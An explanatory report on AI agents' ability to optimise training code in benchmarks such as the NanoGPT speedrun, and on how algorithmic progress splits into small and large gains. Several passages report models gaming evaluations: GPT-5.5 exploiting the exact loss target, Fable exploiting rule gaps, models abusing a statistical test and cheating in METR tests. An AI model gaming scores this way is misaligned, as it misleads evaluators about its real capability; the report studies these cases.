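The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but he described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. The one he called the "coolest" of the batch came from GPT-5.5, which timed the steps in its training logs, noticed that loading the data was slow and rewrote the program that did it. GPT-5.5 also stopped training part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saves time only if the contest ends at exactly that point. The maintainer would have rejected that change as brittle.

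The agents also relied heavily on trial and error. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, and in most runs experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. Each of the two human contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. METR thinks its setup encouraged waste by giving the agents so many chips, but doubts that a more efficient setup would have produced much larger gains.

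In April, Mythos Preview made the training script in Anthropic's task 52 times faster. Three months later Opus 4.8, a different but recent Claude model, could take only 1.5% off another script, record 78. Most of the difference must come from the starting code, as Anthropic's own warning about its task suggests. The first script had plenty of room for improvement, while record 78 had very little and already included some improvements by agents. A model may greatly improve the first kind of code without being able to add much to a system that experts have already optimized, and a lab's own training code is likely to be closer to the second kind.

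### Changing only the optimizer

The speedrun also has an optimizer track, in which contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. They may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting values of the parameters and some other settings. Faster kernels don't help, because running time isn't scored. This rules out some of the easiest engineering gains and pushes agents towards changes in how the model learns.

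Agents have done better here. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect reported leaving GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to work on the track for two weeks that spring. The models carried out about 10,000 runs and used around 14,000 chip-hours. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Opus got down to 2,930, which is 2% fewer.

In that experiment the agents could look up what other people had tried, and Prime Intellect suspected they had relied on it too much. So the company cut off internet access for a second experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covered 18 models and 153 runs of up to eight days. The agents started from a script that needed 3,290 steps. They knew a better method existed, but not what it was. By then the best human result was 2,600 steps.

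Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps. Prime Intellect reports this as closing 81.7% of the gap, using RE-Bench's calculation without the logarithm: (2,726 − 3,290) ÷ (2,600 − 3,290) = 0.817. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% of the gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. These figures are from each model's best run, and some runs lasted much longer than others. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap and Opus 5 about 36%, so the difference between their scores depends heavily on the time limit.

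None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models thought of similar ideas, most of them already in the research literature, and the better models got more out of them by running better experiments. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, even when their own bug had caused it. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change this way. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set one of its records by retuning a setting it had already tried under an earlier recipe.

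The instructions slightly overstated how much the loss varied by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of trusting the stated figure, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results. Even a narrow task scored on a single number can therefore test some of the care that goes into good research.

The newest models show signs of going beyond small adjustments. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train a classifier for small images as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes to an existing solution. Fable started from a stronger solution and added progressive resizing, or training on smaller images first and larger ones later. As the title suggests, Fable was also unusually good at exploiting gaps in the rules.

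MLS-Bench takes the idea of a restricted contest further by requiring a change of method while letting the agent edit only a narrow part of the code. This makes a high score less likely to come from a faster library or a cleverer way of loading data. The drawback is that whoever sets the task has already decided where the improvement must be.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, turned the format into a tool that anyone with a single chip could use. In autoresearch, which he released in March 2026, an agent edits one file of code for training a small language model and tests each change in a five-minute trial. The agent keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting unseen text, and otherwise undoes it before trying another. A person writes the instructions and can leave the agent running overnight.

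The fixed time makes different changes comparable. A larger model may learn more from each step but complete fewer steps in five minutes, so the agent has to find the best balance. The winning design therefore suits a five-minute run on that chip and might not suit a longer one.

Karpathy tried the approach on nanochat, his open project for training a small chatbot. Over about two days, the agent found around 20 changes that improved a small version of the model. The changes also worked on a larger version, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so this is better evidence of useful work than a large speedup on neglected code would be. But it is only one project, and METR counts it as an anecdote.

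### PostTrainBench

Except for some in RE-Bench, all these tasks involve pretraining or something like it. PostTrainBench covers the next stage, post-training. The agent gets a benchmark and a small pretrained model that can't yet follow instructions well, and has ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the model's score. It has to find or create training examples, choose a method and run the training itself. The agent has more to decide than in a speedrun, because it starts with a working model but no working recipe for improving it.

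There are four models, including SmolLM3, and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, health questions, general conversation and software tool use. The overall score is a weighted average across all combinations of model and benchmark. Clark reports that the best agents, running on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored between 25% and 28% in spring 2026. The versions of the four models that their own developers had post-trained scored 51%.

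That human score is hard to match, since professional teams made those versions with far more time and computing power. But the agents' job was easier in one respect, because they could tune each model for a single benchmark, while the developers needed one model that was good at many things. A score of 51% would therefore not show that an agent could replace a post-training team, and a score of 28% doesn't show that it is half as good as one. The results also predate Fable 5 and Opus 5, which did much better than earlier models on the optimizer track.

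Claude was still far behind people on PostTrainBench in the same months that it passed almost every run of RE-Bench. Agents on PostTrainBench had to devise a whole post-training recipe in only ten hours, so they had much more to get wrong.

### What a high score establishes

An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the best will often keep one that scored well by chance, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did in METR's experiment. A high score may therefore not reflect a real improvement. Prime Intellect guards against this by requiring eight runs on random seeds that the agent can't change. The average loss has to be below 3.27859 rather than 3.28, which leaves about a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck. The company added some of its rules after models in earlier experiments abused the statistical test.

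Cheating can distort the result even more than chance can. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June, the outcome depended heavily on how METR detected and counted attempts to cheat. A model may also remember the answer. METR found signs of this when it started agents from a much older speedrun record, because descriptions of later records were in the models' training data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains its models directly on the speedrun.

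If a score passes these checks, it shows that the model can make real improvements to a working program, judged by a fixed measure, without help. A good human comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much skilled labour those improvements would have taken. The skill applies across different kinds of code. In a test reported by EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, and Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100.

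A modest score is limited evidence of how useful a model would be in a lab, because METR's expenditure horizon measures agents working alone. A researcher using the same agent to test ideas might achieve more than either could separately. METR points out that the combination can also do worse, and that only an experiment comparing people with and without AI help could settle the question.

METR now tests models before release with Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a cheaper, constrained version of the contest. It was one of five tasks that METR (2026) gave to Claude Opus 5.5 in September. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member, which it supplemented with its own tests.

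The test carried more weight in the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with a checkable result, based mainly on its strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and what Anthropic had said about it. In the same summary, METR was uncertain but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

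## Where these tasks resemble lab work and where they do not

Starter-code optimization tasks closely resemble some lab work, such as speeding up kernels, but they are a poor match for work on full-scale training, where checking a change is slow and expensive.

### The case for resemblance

Labs rarely start from scratch. Kimi K2's architecture is based on DeepSeek-V3's, and the SmolLM3 team changed one thing at a time in a design that already worked. An agent that tries to improve a working script follows much the same routine.

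Some lab jobs also come with a number to improve. An engineer who speeds up a kernel can time it before and after, and check that its output is still correct. Agents have already done this kind of work on production systems. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which Gemini models write and test many versions of a program. Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. These jobs closely resembled the tests, except that the code was Google's own.

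Ideas from a small contest can also be useful in frontier models. Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun in October 2024, where it cut the training time by 21%. It was later used to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. A person invented Muon, though, so its success is little evidence of what agents can invent.

The tasks also use some of the same skills as lab work. For example, the SmolLM3 team and GPT-5.5 both traced slow training to the program that loads the data, a kind of diagnosis that a lab would value.

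### Who sets the goal

METR acknowledged in the paper introducing RE-Bench that the benchmark's tasks are smaller in scope than real research engineering and have clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops. Most of the later tasks share these features.

A clear objective usually means a single number, but lab staff often have to weigh several. Hugging Face, for example, rejected a mixture-of-experts design because it would have used too much memory on a phone. METR points out that progress is much harder to judge when nobody has decided how to weigh one measure against another, and that many parts of AI research have no existing number to maximize.

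Setting a goal doesn't always take long, though. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 Redwood Research post about software engineering (SWE), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described giving agents two very large software projects. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build. The agents then did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He still had to remind them which metrics mattered most and prompt them to continue when they treated the work as finished.

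Jobs are harder to delegate when success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

### Feedback and the cost of failure

One run of the speedrun takes about a minute and a half. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's experiment, so running them one after another would take about 16 hours. If each trial took a day, the same search would take nearly two years. A lab could run the trials at the same time, but it would need enough chips for all of them.

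Some feedback at a frontier lab is slower still. METR notes that a lab may not learn how well a new pretraining method works on a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on training. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find pretraining relatively hard to improve because the feedback cycle is so long, but they have not measured this. They expect agents to do better at elicitation, which means getting more out of a finished model through better prompts or surrounding software. According to METR, some improvements to post-training and inference (running a finished model) are also cheap to check.

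An agent that tries a bad idea in the speedrun uses about a fifth of a chip-hour and then undoes the change. By contrast, the faulty random seeds in SmolLM3 led to a restart and debugging that used 46,080 chip-hours. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its wider set of software tasks, which includes RE-Bench, differs from real work. According to the list, there are very few tasks where a single mistake has serious consequences, few require careful use of a limited resource, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

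Agents can do well under those conditions while working wastefully. Human speedrun contributors told METR that people in the contest mostly tried ideas on a single chip and moved to all eight for the final experiments. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. METR's agents kept all 32 of their chips busy. Greenblatt also found his agents wasteful on an AI research task, where they spent a lot of time waiting for runs to finish, but he thought better prompting would easily fix some of this.

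### Whether small gains survive at full size

Labs try changes on small models first because the tests take less compute. This works only if the gains carry over to large models, and research on optimizers shows how uncertain that can be.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers on models of four sizes. The family that includes Muon was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Many of the optimizers also had smaller advantages than their inventors had claimed once AdamW was properly tuned. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly reports that the optimizers Lion and Signum could beat AdamW when each training step covered enough text, but lost that advantage on larger models.

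The gains can persist as models grow, however. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept a speedup of nearly 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters by working out how the learning rate and weight decay should change with model size. When they scaled these settings incorrectly, the speedup quickly vanished.

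So the same optimizer can look like a lasting improvement or like one that helps only at small scale, depending on work that a contest with a fixed model size does not reward. RE-Bench's scaling law task does test a simple version of this skill. But even the largest models in the studies by Wen and Qiu are tiny by frontier standards, so a lab would still have to find out whether the results hold for larger ones.

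### Fitting into a shared system

In a typical test, only the agent works with the script, but in a lab, other people have to read the code and may have programs that depend on it.

METR (2026) examined this difference using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in which automated tests decide whether a fix works. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not properly solve the problem. Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also showed them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68%, and METR adjusted its results accordingly.

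The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. An earlier check by METR (2025) found a wider gap on larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, but none of the solutions METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

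Similarly, some of the speedup in the speedrun came from changes that counted under the contest's rules but that the maintainer didn't want in the code. METR estimates that ideas the maintainer would have accepted accounted for only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the speedup from GPT-5.5.

Knowing a system well also makes people much faster. Witkin cites a comparison in which METR's engineers resolved issues in METR's own code 5 to 18 times faster than outside engineers of the kind METR normally uses for its human baselines. A model that works as fast as a skilled newcomer could therefore be far slower than someone who works on that system every day.

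### How reliable a change must be

An optimization task is usually scored on the best result alone, so an agent can fail repeatedly without lowering its score. Greenblatt estimated in March 2026 that agents could complete, with a 50% success rate, some software jobs that would take a person between a month and several years, if the jobs were easy to check and needed few new ideas. He thought the jobs they could complete 90% of the time were much shorter, and expected that these would still be hours or days long at the end of the year.

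Repeated attempts can make up for low reliability when an automatic check separates good results from bad ones. They help less with a fault that raises no error, which is why some of Owen's interviewees wanted such bugs included in tests. Even in the speedrun, where dozens of people had studied a short program, one setting had no effect in the compiled code for months before an AI system found the fault. In a lab, a similar fault could spoil many other people's experiments before anyone found it.

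### Slack in the starting code

Another difference is how much room for improvement, or slack, the starting code has. Cunningham and Shetty give an extreme example from AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up algorithms. An agent made one program 142 times faster by replacing ordinary Python with calls to a standard library for fast matrix calculations. Engineers would normally have made that change long before a program became important to a lab.

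The speedrun gives some idea of how the cost of improvement rises. METR estimates that each 1% gain took about $200 of human labour in the early months and about $2,500 after roughly the 19th record. The early contributors mostly brought in techniques that others had already developed, so the lower figure omits much of the true cost. A model trained on the research literature can make the same kind of rapid progress on a plain script.

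Heavily tuned code can still have many improvements left to find. METR saw little change in the cost of a 1% gain as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, though it doubts this would hold over a wider range.

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model shows how the same agent can look impressive on one program and weak on another. It treats the possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only a fraction λ. The share left on the tree is:

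λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

In this formula, x is spending and r is the speed of finding apples. H marks people and A marks the agent. The first term covers the apples the agent can reach, and the second covers those only people can reach.

Suppose the agent, given enough time, can find 60% of all possible improvements to untouched code. If people have already found 90% of the improvements, the agent can find 60% of the remaining 10%, so it adds only 6% of all possible improvements. If an earlier copy of the agent has already worked on the code, a new copy adds almost nothing.

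Comparing agents with humans corrects for part of this, because a person who starts from the same tuned code will also find fewer improvements. It no longer does so once agents have worked on the code, because the improvements they have made will mainly be ones that agents can find. Labs now use agents constantly, so a new model often starts from code that earlier models have improved. Test scores on code that agents haven't worked on are likely to overstate how much the new model can improve such code.

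Greenblatt tried his agents on an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimized. He tentatively judged that they made as much progress as a strong human professional would in a few days to a bit over a week, far less than the months' worth of work that similar agents had done on his software projects. On the research task, the agents spent most of their time on small adjustments and were not very good at finding ideas or deciding which ones to investigate. Greenblatt did not reveal what they were trying to improve, so the result rests on one expert's impression.

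Other estimates from around that time are similar. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents' contribution to well-optimized code is equivalent to about a week of professional work. In another, they put it at around a month, but call that figure a very loose reading of the evidence. Opus 4.8 gained 1.5% on the speedrun, which was worth about three working days at METR's rate of 16 hours for each 1%. All of these figures predate Fable 5 and Opus 5.

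### Experienced developers in their own code

In the best-known experiment on AI assistance with real software work, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects where they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

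Becker and colleagues found evidence that several conditions contributed to the slowdown, most of which are missing from starter-code optimization tasks. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, the developers knew them very well, and the AI tools lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Yet METR later noted that the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

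The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but the margin of error for each group included no effect.

METR believes the real benefit was probably larger, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say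 how long each task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, examines how much this selection might matter. It starts from an overall speedup of 6% and estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. One estimate of 20% uses assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect. None of these estimates can replace the missing data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the original method as "now unreliable" but concludes that newer models do speed developers up.

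At least one lab's shared code also shows signs of larger gains. Epoch AI analysed the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The time estimates are rough because they came from AI models, but OpenAI accepted all of these changes into a working product.

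METR's newest experiment avoided the selection problem by giving everyone the same task and letting them all use AI, so nobody could hold back a task or had to work unaided. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. But to get this cleaner result, METR went back to a task that involves optimizing starter code. The pilot also compares only two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

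### Selection by scorability

Test designers generally face the same difficulty. Running hundreds of agents is practical only if a program can score them, so benchmarks leave out most tasks that a program can't score. A lab's incremental work might include many such tasks, such as finding out why a training run is disappointing, deciding whether a dataset is good enough or reviewing a colleague's change. A benchmark could therefore represent the lab's work badly even if all of that work were incremental.

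The tasks left out are also likely to be the ones AI does worst on. Greenblatt argues that easy checking helps AI because developers can train models on the task with reinforcement learning, and an agent can keep testing its work and correcting its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programs can score a fifth of a lab's work, and that AI can do 95% of that part but only 40% of the rest. A benchmark drawn from the scorable part would show 95%, but AI could do only 51% of the lab's work overall.

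Greenblatt estimates that when work is easy to check and needs few new ideas, agents can handle jobs about 20 times as long as they can on METR's ordinary software tasks. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, he thinks they can handle jobs only a half to a third as long as on METR's. Agents would then be able to handle jobs about 40 to 60 times as long on the easiest work to check as on typical company work. These are one researcher's rough judgements from early 2026, but they point the same way as the maintainers' reviews.

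He concludes that little current AI research is clearly the easy kind. Most machine learning research at these companies either needs expensive experiments or takes judgement to set up and interpret. Infrastructure and efficiency work is closer to the easy kind.

But labs can change how they divide up their work. A team could write a slow but correct version of a new architecture, then have agents write a fast one and check that the two agree at small scale. Agents can also write their own tests, and if several write them independently, one agent's mistake is less likely to ruin the result. Greenblatt thinks AI companies may find better ways to use AI on such work. If agents became good enough at it, labs might run far more small experiments than people have time for, and make progress differently than they do today.

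How far this can go depends on whether labs can find measures that take little compute and stay trustworthy when an agent tries hard to improve them. GPT-5.5 found a way to exploit the speedrun's exact target despite the contest's careful rules. Greenblatt also gives the example of letting parts of a training run get further out of step with each other, which can speed up training but may make the model learn less well. Finding out whether it does takes an expensive run. He thinks an AI would need research taste at least as good as that of the top human experts to use such runs more efficiently than they do, and he thought this was several years away. But he believes that much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so fast agents with mediocre taste could still speed it up greatly while people supplied the ideas.

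## Whether progress comes from many small gains or a few large ideas

Greenblatt believes that much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research. Testing this requires measuring how much each improvement contributed, because figures on staff time don't measure results.

### Compute multipliers

To compare improvements of different kinds, researchers use the compute multiplier, the factor by which an improvement cuts the computation needed for a given level of performance:

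compute multiplier = computation needed without the change ÷ computation needed with it

A change that lets a model reach the same loss with half the computation has a multiplier of 2. Multipliers compound, because each improvement reduces the computation that remains after the earlier ones. Twenty improvements with a multiplier of 1.1 each give a total of 1.1^20, or about 6.7. That is less than a single idea with a multiplier of 10, but five more small improvements would raise the total to about 10.8.

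A lab with all twenty small improvements and the large idea would be about 67 times as efficient as before. Logarithms are a fair way to divide the credit, as they were for running times in RE-Bench. On a logarithmic scale, the small improvements account for 45% of the progress and the large idea for 55%.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that every frontier AI company regularly finds compute multipliers. Companies find small ones of about 1.2 frequently, medium ones of about 2 sometimes, and very large ones of about 10 "every once in a while". He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. Seven or eight small multipliers a year would produce that decline, as would one very large one every 20 months. Amodei doesn't say how many of each a company finds in a year, so his account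 is consistent with progress coming mainly from small gains or mainly from large ones.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the fourfold rate is too high. It would compound to about 16,000 over seven years, but he estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved perhaps tenfold since the transformer. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company could record a multiplier of 1.5, but an outsider would see only that it had more chips. Byrnes acknowledges that he has no experience training language models, and Amodei may have meant only the recent rate. But Amodei was also arguing that DeepSeek's cheap new model was an ordinary step in a steady fall in costs, which is easier to argue if costs are falling fast.

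### Tracing the trend to its causes

The best-known outside estimate treats progress as a smooth trend. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to variants of this equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N its effective number of parameters, D its effective number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain however large the model. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues calculated the effective numbers by multiplying the real ones by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so each parameter and token counts for more in a model from 2020 than in one from 2015. From the growth rates of these factors, they calculated that the computation needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence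 interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

This equation assumes steady improvement, so it can't show whether the improvement came from hundreds of small changes or from two large ones. It also assumes that all labs were equally good at any given time. Ho later accepted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this could have made him greatly overestimate or underestimate the pace of progress.

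Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual improvements behind the total gain. They started from the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which implies a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Their main method was ablation, which means removing or replacing one component of a system to see how much it contributes. They varied a small transformer's activation function, position encoding, normalization, learning-rate schedule and optimizer one at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a fixed loss.

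Most of these changes had multipliers below 2. The researchers also compared the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of language model before it. The separate gains, including the one from switching to a transformer, multiplied to 21.7. But a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, so the gains partly overlapped. Even after including published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

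The researchers found most of the missing gain in changes whose benefit grows with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, all below 30 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times at an easy target loss to 29 times at a harder one. Extending this trend to a typical large training budget for 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers split a computing budget between model size and training data, contributed a factor of 3.7. All other changes contributed a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains came to about 3,360.

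On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of that total, Chinchilla scaling for 16% and everything else for 12%. That 12% includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, which Clark counts among the rare big ideas. All the smaller changes the researchers had tested account for the remaining factor of only about 1.3, or 3% of the progress.

If this is right, small improvements have contributed very little. But the estimate for the transformer depends on a large extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that in an earlier version of the study, none of the LSTM runs used more than 10^17 operations, whereas a 2023 budget was about 10^22. That version also gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations, so the exact figure is uncertain. The general pattern is more robust, because the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach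 and colleagues changed the gap between the two trends by 25% in either direction.

Chinchilla scaling is also an odd example of a large idea, because it is tuning. Developers trained the same kind of model on more data relative to its size, and the gain was large only because training runs had become large. Counting it as incremental work raises the incremental share of the progress from 3% to 19%.

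Using the 72% to judge what lab researchers do now has another problem, because measured algorithmic progress can grow just from buying more chips. A lab could train transformers with mixture-of-experts from the start, never improve its methods and buy more chips every year. Its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The transformer's own multiplier has also grown with computing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 with the budgets of 2017, and it rose to 352 by 2023 because budgets grew. Neither the original gain nor the rise shows whether later progress came from large ideas or small ones.

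*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training computation, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. However, some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. If part of that difference comes from unpublished methods, studies of published methods will not measure that part.

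AI has progressed a lot without replacing the transformer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that matching GPT-2, which was already a transformer, cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold reduction might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips. These factors are guesses, but they show how several moderate gains can multiply into a very large one. Karpathy said many of his latest improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, where the contribution of each change is easier to see.

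### Sorting the speedrun records

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the time for each record and the changes behind it. The first 21 entries, from May 2024 to January 2025, cut training time from 45 minutes to 2.93 minutes, a 15.3-fold speedup. The first entry is the starting script, and the other 20 are improvements. The table sorts these by their main change and gives each kind's share of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale.

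| Kind of change | Examples | Records | Combined speedup | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network design | A different activation function; extra connections between layers | 8 | 3.04 | 41% |
| Attention pattern | Limiting how far back each token can look, and widening the limit during training | 2 | 1.55 | 16% |
| Tuning | Learning rate; batch size | 3 | 1.54 | 16% |
| Systems and number formats | A newer version of PyTorch, the software library; less precise numbers | 5 | 1.51 | 15% |
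| Optimizer | Muon and a refinement of it | 2 | 1.41 | 13% |

Many records combine several changes, so the categories are rough. The second entry, for example, tuned the learning rate and introduced a better position encoding. Counting it as network design would raise network design's share to 54% and reduce tuning's to about 3%.

The sizes of the steps don't depend on the categories. No record made training 1.5 times as fast as the one before. The three largest each cut training time by 30% or slightly more, and together they supplied 40% of the progress. The other 17 averaged a speedup of about 10% and together made training 5.1 times as fast. The contest is therefore close to a textbook case of many small gains multiplying into a large one.

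By March 2026, 77 NanoGPT speedrun records had produced a 31-fold speedup. METR used Claude Code to help sort the records by how deep the idea behind each one was. Shallow and moderate changes accounted for a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. By then individual gains had become tiny. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists six engineering changes that each saved between half a second and three seconds.

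But many of these gains were small steps for the person editing the script because they drew on larger work by others. METR also sorted the records by where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries supplied a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. One of the three largest gains came from FlexAttention, a sophisticated new tool for running different attention patterns efficiently, which was fairly simple to use in the script. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, after contestants had caught up with existing research.

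### Why a small contest favours small gains

The speedrun began with a transformer, so the largest change that Gundlach and colleagues identified was already in the starting script. Its models also stay about the same size, which hides any benefit that grows with scale. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work by Gundlach and colleagues, none of the speedrun's improvements clearly has a benefit of that kind. A new design also has to beat a heavily tuned script straight away to count as a record, so a promising idea that would need six months of refinement sets no record in the meantime.

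The rules exclude other improvements. In January 2025 one contestant used a more efficient tokenizer to reach the target in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99. Jordan called the result very interesting but didn't count it, because contestants may not change the training tokens.

Some of the speedrun's gains may also be tricks that work at only one model size. The follow-up compares the two methods over 2019 to 2023, the years both cover. Projecting the speedrun's rate back over those years gives a 6.8-fold gain, but the ablations account for only 2.9-fold. Contestants may have fitted their script too closely to the contest, or the ablations may have missed real improvements. The one direct test at a larger size was fairly encouraging. Jordan used the October 2024 script to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as in the contest, and it matched GPT-2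 for $233 instead of $576. That 2.5-fold saving is smaller than the roughly 3.5-fold speedup the script had reached in the contest by then, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

### Gains from data and from making scale possible

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data, one of the things the speedrun holds fixed. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of them, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 times and better recipes 3.7 times. These gains overlapped too, since upgrading both gave 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, rather than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two.

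Most of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, which is incremental work. Patel and Han relay Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could simply test many such changes. This is some of the best evidence for Clark's view of how the field advances. But Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text without much harm.

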